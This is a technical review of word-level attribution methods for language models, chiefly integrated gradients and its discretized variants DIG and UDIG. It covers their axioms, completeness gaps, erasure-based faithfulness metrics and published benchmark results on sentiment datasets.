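# Word-level attribution for language models: methods, baselines, computing cost and faithfulness compared with integrated gradients

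## Scoring the words of a text: models, gradients and tests

A word-level attribution method gives each word of a text an attribution score, which measures how much the word contributed to a language model's output. People use the scores to check whether a classifier relies on sensible words, or to find the cause of a wrong answer. Two families of methods are in common use. Integrated gradients (IG), introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), changes all the words together in small steps, from an uninformative baseline to the real text, and adds up the slopes of the output along the way. Per-word methods change one word at a time, often by replacing it with a mask token, a placeholder for a hidden word. The two families can rank the words of the same sentence differently, and they need different amounts of computation.

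### From a sentence to a probability

The Stanford Sentiment Treebank contains sentences from film reviews, each labeled as positive or negative in sentiment. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, use three of these sentences to illustrate what explanations are for. Their example classifier correctly labels "the year's best and most unpredictable comedy" as positive, with a probability of 0.91. It misclassifies "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama", giving the correct label, negative, a probability of only 0.18.

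The probability alone leaves the cause of the error open. Perhaps "handsome" outweighed "unfulfilling". Or perhaps "suspense" and "drama" lean positive because the training reviews happened to praise thrillers, which would be a fault in the data and would affect many other sentences. A score for each word would separate the two cases. A positive score marks a word that pushed the chosen output up, a negative score one that pushed it down. (The choice of output matters. With two classes, anyone who scores the probability of "negative" instead of "positive" gets the same numbers with every sign flipped.)

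Before a language model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens. *Words, Morphemes, and Characters* (Mueller, 2026) defines tokens as a model's units of input, usually but not always smaller than words. A table gives each token an embedding, which is a list of numbers set during training. In the base version of BERT, a widely used model from 2018, each list has 768 numbers. A sentence of $m$ tokens therefore becomes a grid with $m$ rows, and $x_{ij}$ is the $j$-th number in the row of token $i$.

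In the forward pass, the model's layers transform this grid step by step until one number per class comes out. These numbers are the logits, $z_1, z_2$ and so on, and they can take any value. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

With two classes, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits. If the logit for the positive class is 2.3 higher than the logit for the negative class, the probability of the positive class is 0.91, as for the comedy above.

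The backward pass starts from one chosen output and computes, in a single sweep, how fast that output would change with each number in the grid. *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022) describes the steps for sentiment sentences: look up the embeddings, run them forward to two logits, then take the derivative of one logit with respect to the embeddings. The derivatives form a second grid of the same shape as the first. One forward pass plus one backward pass makes a gradient evaluation, the natural unit for measuring the computation used by any gradient method.

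BERT and its relative RoBERTa are masked language models, which are trained to predict hidden words in a text from the words on both sides (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*). Further training on labelled examples then turns the model into a classifier. Generative models such as the GPT series are trained to predict the next token from the tokens to its left. For these models, the output to explain is typically the log-probability of a token or of a whole answer. For instance, *ABLE* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in a multiple-choice option and scores the words of the question against that sum.

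The difference in training affects what can replace a missing word. A masked model has a mask token that appeared constantly in its training, but GPT-2 has none, as Enguehard (2023) notes in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, so it needs another replacement. BERT-type models are small by current standards, but researchers still use them to score words. For example, *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) computes integrated gradients with RoBERTa-base and uses a larger generative model for other kinds of score.

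### From a gradient to a score for a word

The derivative $\partial F/\partial x_{ij}$ is the slope of the chosen output $F$ with respect to one embedding dimension of one token. If it is near zero, a small change in that dimension barely changes $F$.

A slope is not yet a contribution. In a linear model, where the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, people usually look at the weight multiplied by the value of the input, because a large weight on an input of zero contributes nothing. Sundararajan and colleagues call the analogous product for a neural network a reasonable starting point. Summed over the dimensions of a token, it gives the method known as gradient times input:

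$$a_i = \sum_j x_{ij}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_{ij}}$$

The formula can also be read as an estimate of the effect of removing a token, which connects it to per-word methods. If $F$ were linear between the embedding of token $i$ and zero, setting the whole embedding to zero would lower the output by exactly $a_i$. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, describe gradient times input this way, as a first-order estimate of the effect of zeroing an input, and *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (2018) uses it as a low-compute simulation of leaving a word out. One gradient evaluation scores every token at once, which was one reason Wang and colleagues chose it to study 239 language models with 1,200 questions each.

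Summing over dimensions preserves the sign of a token's score, which the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares) discards. Suppose one token has three embedding dimensions whose products of slope and value are 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1, and a second token has −0.5, 0.2 and −0.1. The sums are 0.4 and −0.4, but the L2 norm is 0.55 for both, so a word that supports the prediction gets the same score as a word that counts against it. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) considers the L2 norm as well as the sum. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, and Enguehard both use the plain sum.

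Some words span several tokens, so their token scores have to be combined. In *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) use a RoBERTa model that rates how goal-directed a text is. RoBERTa's tokenizer splits "unmotivated" into three tokens. They match the tokens to the word by their positions in the text and add the scores. With invented scores of −0.05, −0.20 and −0.10, the word gets −0.35. If they left the scores separate, a one-token word with −0.25 would rank as more strongly negative than any part of "unmotivated", even though the whole word has a more negative score.

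Summing the token scores in each word also keeps the total over words equal to the total over tokens, which averaging would not do. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) gives this as its reason for summing. To compare models with different tokenizers, Wang and colleagues first spread each token's score evenly over its characters, then sum the character scores in each word.

Adding up the scores of a word's pieces hides which piece scored high. *DePass* (2025) observes that a high score on one piece can mark the trigger for the model's memory of the full word. On the other hand, looking only at pieces can produce disagreements that matter little to a reader. In one of Enguehard's examples, the tokenizer splits "greasiest" into "gr", "ea" and "siest". Integrated gradients puts "gr" among the top fifth of tokens, while a variant that handles one word at a time puts "ea" there, so the two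 methods pick out the same word despite differing on the token.

### Why an important input can have a gradient of zero

Gradient times input rests on the assumption that the slope at the real text is a fair guide to the whole distance between the text and its absence. Sundararajan and colleagues show how badly this can fail with a network of one input:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

ReLU, a standard component of neural networks, returns its argument when that is positive and zero otherwise. Let $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, with baseline $x = 0$ and real input $x = 2$. Then $f(0) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1) = 0$ and $f(2) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(-1) = 1$. Only the input changed, so it must account for the entire rise from 0 to 1. But $f$ rises with slope 1 only until $x = 1$ and is flat after that, so the gradient at $x = 2$ is 0, and gradient times input is $2 \times 0 = 0$.

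This is called saturation. If the input were 0.5, on the sloping part, gradient times input would be 0.5, which is exactly $f(0.5) - f(0)$. The method is accurate as long as the function is straight, but fails once it bends. Integrated gradients fixes this by adding up the slopes along the whole path from 0 to 2. In a review, the effect of a word such as "superb" can similarly have reached its ceiling, so that making the word slightly stronger or weaker changes nothing, while deleting it might change the output a great deal.

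Saturation also occurs at the end of a classifier, in the softmax. With two classes, the gradient of the probability $p$ equals $p(1-p)$ times the gradient of the difference between the logits. That factor is 0.08 at a probability of 0.91 and 0.001 at 0.999, so all the gradients are tiny when a prediction is very confident. This is fairly harmless for ranking words, because it shrinks every word's score by the same factor. Flat regions inside the network do more harm, since they can reduce one word's score to almost zero without affecting the scores of its neighbours.

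Shrikumar and colleagues nonetheless advise computing scores before the final softmax or sigmoid (the two-class counterpart of softmax), for a reason that applies beyond gradients. If a sigmoid takes $x_1 + x_2$ and both inputs are 0 in the baseline, raising $x_1$ alone to 100 raises the output from 0.5 to 1, and $x_1$ gets a contribution of 0.5. If both inputs rise to 100, the output still cannot exceed 1, and each gets 0.25. Measured on the sum that enters the sigmoid, $x_1$ contributes 100 in both cases. Scores for a single logit can also mislead, because a word that raises all logits equally would get a high score without affecting the probabilities. To correct for this, Shrikumar and colleagues subtract the word's average score over the classes, which for two classes is the same as scoring half the difference between the logits.

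The same paper gives an example from a network trained to recognise DNA sequences containing two particular patterns together. In the sequence plotted, gradient times input missed one of the patterns. The paper's own method, DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference input, found both. This is modest evidence, because DeepLIFT's inventors chose the example, but it shows that the failure can occur in a trained network as well as in a one-line formula.

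### Faithful or merely convincing

A word's score can look right and still be wrong about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model relied on, from plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. Earlier work often conflated the two. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case, because nothing warns the judge that it is wrong.

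They therefore argue that asking people whether the highlighted words look right cannot test faithfulness, because anyone who could tell would already understand the model and need no explanation. Measuring whether users make better decisions cannot test it either. Their example is a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model made its predictions.

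The study by Aghababaei and colleagues shows how easily the two aims mix in practice. To make their highlights readable, they set to zero any score whose sign disagrees with the overall prediction, and they pool the scores of grammatically linked words, so that "not" shares its weight with "lazy". Three psychologists then rated the result and found false alarms in about a fifth of the texts. These steps and this check are sensible for an aid to reading, but the check would mislead as a test of faithfulness, because a "false alarm" may accurately mark a word on which the model wrongly relied.

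Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating an explanation method as either faithful or not. An explanation simplifies the model, so somebody will always find an input where it doesn't match the model's behavior. It is more useful to measure how faithful a method is for a given model and task.

### Three erasure metrics

The usual measurements remove words and watch the output. If the high-scoring words really mattered, the model should become less confident without them, and should remain confident with little else. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, gave two such erasure metrics their standard form. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of the class that the model predicts for the full text $x$, and let $r$ be the words with the highest scores. Then

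$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus r)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r)$$

where $x \setminus r$ is the text without those words and $p(r)$ is the probability when the model gets those words alone. High comprehensiveness is good. Low sufficiency is good, which takes some getting used to: the quantity is the confidence lost by keeping only the top words. Sanyal and Ren use both, along with a third metric that they trace to earlier work on DeepLIFT:

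$$\text{log-odds} = \log \frac{p(x^{(k)})}{p(x)}$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the text with its top $k$ per cent of words replaced by zero padding, and more negative values are better. The name is a misnomer, because odds are $p/(1-p)$ and the formula is the logarithm of a ratio of two probabilities. For all three metrics, researchers report the average over many texts.

For example, suppose a classifier labels the invented ten-word sentence "The plot drags but the acting is warm and funny" as positive, and an attribution method gives its highest scores to "warm" and "funny". At the usual cut of 20%, $r$ consists of those two words. Suppose also that the classifier responds as follows.

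| Text given to the classifier | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| Full sentence | 0.90 |
| "warm" and "funny" deleted | 0.30 |
| "warm" and "funny" replaced by padding | 0.36 |
| Only "warm" and "funny" kept | 0.85 |

Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60. Sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. Log-odds is the natural logarithm of 0.36/0.90, or about −0.92. All three are good results. A poor method might have put "the" and "is" on top. Deleting those could leave the probability at 0.89, for a comprehensiveness of 0.01, and keeping only those might give 0.52, for a sufficiency of 0.38. (Note that "The plot drags but the acting is and" resembles nothing a reviewer would write, which is the root of a serious doubt about all such tests.)

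Sanyal and Ren print the formula for comprehensiveness with its two terms reversed, as $p(x^{(k)}) - p(x)$, which would turn the 0.60 above into −0.60. The mistake is in the formula, since they write that higher is better and report positive values for the good methods. Their results fit the ERASER order, which recent work such as *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models* (2026) also uses.

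Other differences are deliberate. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* divides the drop by the original probability, so a drop of 0.60 becomes 0.67. *Lost in Interpretation* (2026) reports sufficiency with higher values as better. Aghababaei and colleagues take the absolute value of the change in output and also rank words by the absolute value of their scores. Ranking this way can change which words are removed. If "funny" scores 0.5, "drags" −0.4 and "warm" 0.3, a signed ranking removes "funny" and "warm", whereas an absolute ranking removes "funny" and "drags". Because "funny" supports the prediction and "drags" opposes it, removing both may barely change the probability.

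The size of the cut also varies between papers. Enguehard follows Sanyal and Ren in using a single cut of 20%. DeYoung and colleagues average over cuts of 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of the tokens, which suits documents of several hundred words better than a ten-word sentence, where 5% is half a word. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) averages over 0, 10, 20 and 50%. A comprehensiveness of 0.3 in one paper and 0.4 in another therefore does not show which method is better, even if both papers use the same model.

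Comparing methods within one study is more informative. The table shows DeYoung and colleagues' results on film reviews for four ways of scoring the tokens of one BERT-based classifier. Attention scores are the weights the model uses to combine information from different tokens. LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on many altered copies of the text. The second column measures how well the scores pick out the passages that human annotators marked as evidence, and higher is better.

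| Source of the scores | Agreement with annotators | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention agrees best with the annotators but has the lowest comprehensiveness of the three real methods. LIME is hardly closer to the annotators than random scores are, but it does best on both erasure metrics. The most plausible method here is therefore not the most faithful, as far as erasure captures faithfulness. The random scores also provide a baseline for judging small values. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset in the same benchmark, attention reaches a comprehensiveness of 0.037, only slightly above the 0.034 for random scores.

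## Integrated gradients and its variants for text

Gradient times input relies on a single slope, taken at the real text. Integrated gradients uses the average slope over the whole route from the baseline to the real input. Let $x$ be the grid of embeddings for the real text and $x'$ the baseline, a grid of the same shape that might hold the embedding of a padding token in every row. The score for dimension $j$ of token $i$ is then

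$$\mathrm{IG}_{ij}(x) = (x_{ij} - x'_{ij}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_{ij}}\, d\alpha$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the whole grid moves along a straight line, so at $\alpha = 0.5$ every token is halfway between its baseline embedding and its real one. A token's attribution score is the sum of its scores over $j$.

In practice a sum has to stand in for the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues compute the gradient at $m$ evenly spaced points:

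$$\mathrm{IG}_{ij}(x) \approx (x_{ij} - x'_{ij}) \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_{ij}}$$

Each point is one step and takes one gradient evaluation. With a single step and a baseline of zeros, the formula is exactly gradient times input.

In the saturation example, the path runs from 0 to 2, and the slope is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second. The average slope is 0.5, so the score is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, which equals the full rise. With five steps, the gradient is taken at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, where the slopes are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the score is $2 \times 2/5 = 0.8$. With 25 steps it is 0.96, and with 101 steps it is 0.99.

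Integrated gradients can still give every word a score of zero if the entire line from the baseline to the real text lies in a flat region, where every slope is zero. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), which proposes a rival method for generative models, points out that this happens even if a small push out of that region would change the output. In that case the output is the same at the baseline and at the real text, so there is no difference to share out among the words. The problem lies in the choice of baseline more than in the integration.

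### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues justified the method by its mathematical properties because they could not think of an experiment that would distinguish a faulty attribution method from a faulty model or from the side effects of altering the data. In the table, a "feature" is a single number in the grid.

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity | If the baseline and the input differ in one feature and give different outputs, that feature gets a nonzero score |
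| Dummy | A feature that $F$ does not depend on gets a score of zero |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks with the same output for every input get the same scores |
| Linearity | The scores for $aF + bG$ are $a$ times the scores for $F$ plus $b$ times the scores for $G$ |
| Completeness | The scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$ |
| Symmetry | If swapping two features never changes $F$, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal scores |

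Gradient times input fails sensitivity, as the saturation example shows. DeepLIFT passes sensitivity but fails implementation invariance, because it replaces slopes with ratios of differences inside the network, and those depend on how the network is built. Take these two networks:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big), \qquad g = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

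The networks $f$ and $g$ have the same output for every input. At $x_1 = 3$, $x_2 = 1$, with a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients attributes 1.5 to $x_1$ and −0.5 to $x_2$ for both networks. DeepLIFT's basic rule gives the same attributions for $f$, but 2 and −1 for $g$.

Because integrated gradients is linear, the scores for the difference between two of a classifier's logits equal the scores for the first logit minus the scores for the second. Anyone who has scored both logits can therefore get the scores for the difference without running the model again.

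Completeness follows from the chain rule. The total change in the output along the line is the integral of its rate of change, which splits into one term per feature:

$$F(x) - F(x') = \int_0^1 \frac{d}{d\alpha} F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\, d\alpha = \sum_{i,j} \mathrm{IG}_{ij}(x)$$

If a classifier gives a review a probability of 0.90 and the baseline a probability of 0.50, the scores of all the tokens add up to 0.40.

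The original proof of completeness assumed only that $F$ is continuous and has a slope almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021) point out in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* that this is not enough. For $F = \max(x_1, x_2)$, the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) runs exactly along the crease where the two slopes are undefined, so the scores are undefined too. Lerma and Lucas prove completeness for any function whose rate of change is bounded, provided the slopes exist almost everywhere on the line. This matters little to users, because a trained text model is unlikely to have a crease exactly along the path.

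### The completeness gap

Completeness holds exactly for the integral but only approximately for the sum over $m$ steps. The error is called the completeness gap, or Delta. In the saturation example, the gap is 20% with five steps and 4% with 25. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking the gap and adding steps until it is small. They found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the gap within 5%, but used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model because its output was highly nonlinear. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, still lists 20 to 300 as typical.

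*A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the gap equals the numerical error of the integral taken over all features together. If one word's score is 0.1 too high and another's is 0.1 too low, the two errors cancel and don't show up in the gap. A large gap is therefore a reliable warning, but a small one is only weak evidence that the individual scores are accurate. The gap also measures only numerical error, so the scores can add up perfectly and still reflect how the model behaves on inputs that no one would ever give it.

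### Why a straight line

A path method replaces the straight line with some other route $\gamma(t)$ from the baseline to the real input:

$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\gamma(t))}{\partial x_{ij}}\, \frac{d\gamma_{ij}}{dt}\, dt$$

Sundararajan and colleagues stated two theorems to justify the straight-line path, both of which have turned out to need correction. According to the first, path methods are the only methods that always satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. According to the second, the straight line is the only path that also satisfies symmetry.

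Friedman proved the first theorem in economics in 2004, for sharing the cost of a project among its users. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) showed that it does not apply to neural networks as it stands. Extra demand never lowers the cost of a project, and no user pays a negative share, but a word can lower a network's output. If negative scores are possible, paths that double back also satisfy the axioms, and Friedman's theorem does not cover them. For example, let $F = x_1 x_2$, and take a path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) that first goes once anticlockwise around the unit square, then along the bottom and up the right-hand side. It gives $x_1$ a score of −1 and $x_2$ a score of 2. These add up to the correct total of 1, but $x_1$ gets a negative score even though raising it never lowers $F$ in the square.

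Lundstrom and colleagues exclude such cases by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which says that no score may be negative if no feature can lower the output as it moves from the baseline to its real value. The methods that satisfy this axiom along with completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly the monotonic path methods, in which each feature moves in only one direction, and averages over such paths.

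The Shapley value (called Shapley–Shubik in the economics literature), a well-known rival to integrated gradients, is one of these averages. It switches features from their baseline values to their real values one at a time and averages each feature's effect on the output over every possible order. Suppose $F = \min(x_1, x_2)$, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). On the straight line between them, $x_1$ is always the smaller value, so integrated gradients gives it the full score of 1. If the features switch one at a time, the output rises only at the second switch, so the feature that switches last gets the full score. Averaged over the two orders, each feature gets ½. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer over the other is somewhat subjective.

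The second theorem has a different gap, because the symmetry axiom applies only if the two features start from equal values and end at equal values. In all other cases the path may bend. The axiom does apply to $F = x_1 x_2$ with a path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where the score of $x_1$ is the area under the path and the score of $x_2$ is the area above it. A straight path gives equal scores, as symmetry requires, but a path that sags below the diagonal does not. Lerma and Lucas construct a path that bends where the axiom doesn't apply, though they call it artificial and see no reason to give up the straight line. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025) close the gap by adding affine scale invariance, an axiom under which a change of units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius, must leave the scores unchanged. Integrated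 gradients is the only monotonic path method that satisfies both this axiom and symmetry. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn still think it unlikely that any single attribution method is best for every purpose.

The uniqueness results support integrated gradients less strongly for text than they may seem to. The features are embedding dimensions, and a trained model would rarely treat two of them as interchangeable, so the symmetry axiom rules out little. None of the axioms requires the model to produce sensible outputs at the points along the path.

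### Points on the path that are not words

A model such as BERT receives only embeddings from a table of about 30,000 tokens. Sanyal and Ren object that the points on a straight line between the padding embedding and the embedding of "good" are not in that table, and may be far from every embedding that is. The gradients at these out-of-distribution points may therefore reveal little about how the model handles real text. Enguehard adds that because integrated gradients moves all the words at once, the model receives a sequence of half-changed words, which together may mean nothing, or something quite different from the original sentence.

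Some evidence suggests that language models can handle points between words. *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025) tested generative models on a point between the embeddings of "cats" and "dogs". The models treated it as an animal, and whether they said it meows depended on where it lay between the two. When asked to repeat a point between "apples" and "bananas", a model showed no sign of confusing it with a third word. This only partly answers the objection, because a point halfway between two animals is much easier for a model to handle than one halfway between a word and a padding token, when every other word in the sentence is also halfway to padding.

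*Jacobian Scopes* (2026) has less encouraging results for generative models. It compares a gradient score computed at the real text with a version integrated from an all-zero baseline, and attributes the distortions in the integrated version to the out-of-distribution part of the path. (The score at the real text is the paper's own method.)

Another approach is to use a baseline embedding that appeared in the model's training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses the mask embedding as the baseline, with a language model trained to fill in masked tokens at every position. Only the two ends of the resulting path are states the model was trained on, though the paper describes the path as consisting of such states. In training, each position holds either a mask or a word, never a mixture such as 40% of one and 60% of the other.

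### Discretized integrated gradients

Sanyal and Ren bend the path so that it passes close to real words. Their method, discretized integrated gradients (DIG), keeps the idea of adding up gradients but lets the distance between neighboring points vary:

$$\mathrm{DIG}_{ij}(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F(x^k)}{\partial x_{ij}}\,\big(x_{ij}^{k+1} - x_{ij}^{k}\big)$$

Evenly spaced points on a straight line give ordinary integrated gradients again. The points should lie close to words in the embedding table, and in each dimension they should move steadily from the baseline's value to the word's value. The second requirement is the monotonic condition, which Sanyal and Ren consider necessary for the sum to approximate the integral. Real words almost never satisfy it in all 768 dimensions, so the algorithm looks for a suitable word and then adjusts its embedding.

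It starts from the real word $w$ and works back towards the baseline $w'$. The first stage, anchor search, considers the nearest neighbors of $w$ in the embedding table (500 of them in the main setting) and picks one as the anchor, $a$. The second stage, called Monotonize, keeps each dimension of the anchor that lies between $w'$ and $w$ and replaces the others with a value one small step from $w$:

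$$c_j = \begin{cases} a_j & \text{if } a_j \text{ lies between } w'_j \text{ and } w_j \\ w_j - \frac{1}{m}(w_j - w'_j) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The adjusted point $c$ joins the path. The anchor then replaces $w$, and the two stages repeat until the path has $m$ points.

Greedy and MaxCount are the two rules for picking the anchor. Greedy applies Monotonize to every neighbor and takes the one that moves least. MaxCount takes the neighbor with the most dimensions already in the permitted range. The rules can pick different neighbors. Suppose embeddings had three dimensions, the word was (0.8, −0.4, 0.6), the baseline was all zeros and $m$ was 10. One neighbor, (0.5, −0.6, 0.3), has two dimensions in range, and Monotonize changes the other from −0.6 to −0.36, a move of 0.24. A second neighbor, (0.82, −0.41, 0.3), has only one dimension in range, but the other two are just outside it,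 and Monotonize moves the neighbor to (0.72, −0.36, 0.3), a distance of 0.11. MaxCount therefore picks the first neighbor and Greedy picks the second.

To measure how far a path strays from real words, Sanyal and Ren define the word-approximation error, the average distance from each point $w^k$ on the path to the nearest embedding in the vocabulary $V$:

$$\mathrm{WAE}_w = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \min_{v \in V} \mathrm{dist}(w^k, v)$$

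DIG with MaxCount substantially lowers this error on the two-class Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST2), although the points still do not coincide with words. The error falls from 0.302 to 0.173 for BERT, from 0.669 to 0.439 for RoBERTa, and from 0.344 to 0.227 for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT.

Adding steps in integrated gradients samples the same straight line more finely, but DIG's path is bent, and each extra step requires another search and produces a different, longer path. This has an unwanted effect on the completeness gap, which the table shows for DistilBERT on SST2 with MaxCount.

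| Steps ($m$) | IG: gap | IG: log-odds | DIG: gap | DIG: log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.1% | −0.984 | 2.3% | −1.252 |
| 30 | 3.4% | −0.950 | 4.9% | −1.259 |
| 100 | 1.2% | −0.933 | 9.8% | −1.258 |
| 300 | 0.7% | −0.940 | 11.0% | −1.242 |

To reduce DIG's gap, Sanyal and Ren up-sample the path by inserting the midpoint between each pair of consecutive points. Each round roughly doubles the number of points without changing the path. Starting from 30 steps, three rounds reduce the gap from 4.9% to 1.9%, while the word-approximation error hardly rises, from 0.227 to 0.233. Log-odds gets slightly worse, from −1.259 to −1.181. The size of the neighborhood has much the same effect as the number of steps. With 10 neighbors instead of 500, the gap is 21.4%, but log-odds is practically the same. A more accurate integral did not improve results on the erasure metric in any of these trials.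 Aghababaei and colleagues say that DIG preserves completeness but that its search for nearby words requires a lot of computation.

### Results against integrated gradients

Sanyal and Ren tested DIG on three models and three sets of film reviews: all 1,821 test sentences of SST2 and 2,000 reviews each from IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes. They used the padding token as the baseline for both DIG and ordinary integrated gradients. The table gives log-odds at the 20% cut (more negative is better).

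| Dataset | Model | IG | DIG, Greedy | DIG, MaxCount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | DistilBERT | −0.950 | −1.222 | −1.259 |
| SST2 | RoBERTa | −0.738 | −0.756 | −0.826 |
| SST2 | BERT | −0.670 | −0.879 | −0.777 |
| IMDB | DistilBERT | −0.446 | −0.878 | −0.795 |
| IMDB | RoBERTa | −0.733 | −0.683 | −0.470 |
| IMDB | BERT | −0.641 | −1.152 | −0.995 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | DistilBERT | −0.424 | −0.501 | −0.467 |
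| Rotten Tomatoes | RoBERTa | −0.368 | −0.393 | −0.361 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | BERT | −0.789 | −1.056 | −0.874 |

The better of the two DIG variants beats integrated gradients in eight of the nine settings. The gains are large for BERT and DistilBERT and small or negative for RoBERTa. Sanyal and Ren write that DIG beats all the other methods on every metric in those eight settings, but their own results do not support this. For RoBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes, integrated gradients has slightly higher comprehensiveness (0.149 against 0.148). For BERT, gradient times input has better (lower) sufficiency than both DIG variants on all three datasets, for example 0.398 against 0.416 and 0.430 on Rotten Tomatoes.

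It is less clear why DIG does better. If closeness to real words is the reason, careful choice of anchors should matter a lot. Using DistilBERT, Sanyal and Ren tried picking the anchor at random from the entire vocabulary. On IMDB, this gave a log-odds of −0.834, compared with −0.446 for integrated gradients and −0.878 for the best version of DIG. On Rotten Tomatoes, the figures were −0.474, −0.424 and −0.501. Random anchors thus achieve about 90% of DIG's improvement over integrated gradients on IMDB and about 65% on Rotten Tomatoes. Picking at random among near neighbors did a little better than picking from the entire vocabulary on IMDB (−0.854) and a little worse on Rotten Tomatoes (−0.460).

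Sanyal and Ren take the success of random anchors as evidence that staying near words helps. It seems at least as plausible that the benefit comes instead from how Monotonize spaces the points. A random word will have many dimensions outside the permitted range, and Monotonize overwrites all of them, so the resulting point need not be near any word.

The direct evidence on closeness is also limited. Across the nine settings, the average correlation between word-approximation error and log-odds is 0.32, where a positive value means that paths closer to words go with better scores. Sanyal and Ren call this weak and do not claim a causal link. Each correlation is calculated from only three points (integrated gradients, Greedy and MaxCount), and the nine values range from −0.68 to 1.00. The value of 0.00 printed for RoBERTa on SST2 seems to be wrong, because the errors and log-odds reported for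 that setting give 0.72. Correcting it would raise the average to 0.40.

In the last experiment, Sanyal and Ren took 50 sentences of 5 to 25 words from each of SST2 and Rotten Tomatoes, and turned each method's scores into highlights of varying intensity. Annotators saw the model's prediction and ranked DIG, integrated gradients and GradientShap (an approximation of integrated gradients) by how well the highlights justified it. DIG had a significantly better average rank than integrated gradients on both datasets, with p-values below 0.001 and 0.0001. By Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction, this result is about plausibility, so it cannot settle which method is more faithful. Sanyal and Ren also judge the highlights from integrated gradients to be better in three of the ten example sentences they print.

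All of these comparisons use the padding baseline. When Enguehard repeated them with the mask token as the baseline, DIG no longer beat integrated gradients.

### Keeping the anchors near the line

DIG searches for each new anchor among the neighbors of the previous one, so the path can drift. Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, object that the points can end up far from both the word and the baseline, and unevenly spaced between them. Their variant, UDIG, first places equally spaced points on the straight line, as integrated gradients does. It then searches for words near each point, picks an anchor with Greedy or MaxCount, and applies Monotonize. Because the points on the line are fixed in advance, an off-course anchor does not affect where the next search starts.

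The table shows the median completeness gap for both methods. SQuAD is a question-answering dataset in which the model predicts where in a passage the answer starts and ends.

| Dataset and model | DIG | UDIG |
|---|---|---|
| SST2, DistilBERT | 33.0% | 25.2% |
| SST2, BERT | 43.6% | 25.9% |
| IMDB, DistilBERT | 30.5% | 20.1% |
| IMDB, BERT | 110.4% | 15.5% |
| Rotten Tomatoes, DistilBERT | 34.6% | 31.5% |
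| Rotten Tomatoes, BERT | 71.8% | 26.0% |
| SQuAD, BERT (start of answer) | 36.9% | 18.8% |
| SQuAD, BERT (end of answer) | 38.4% | 20.0% |

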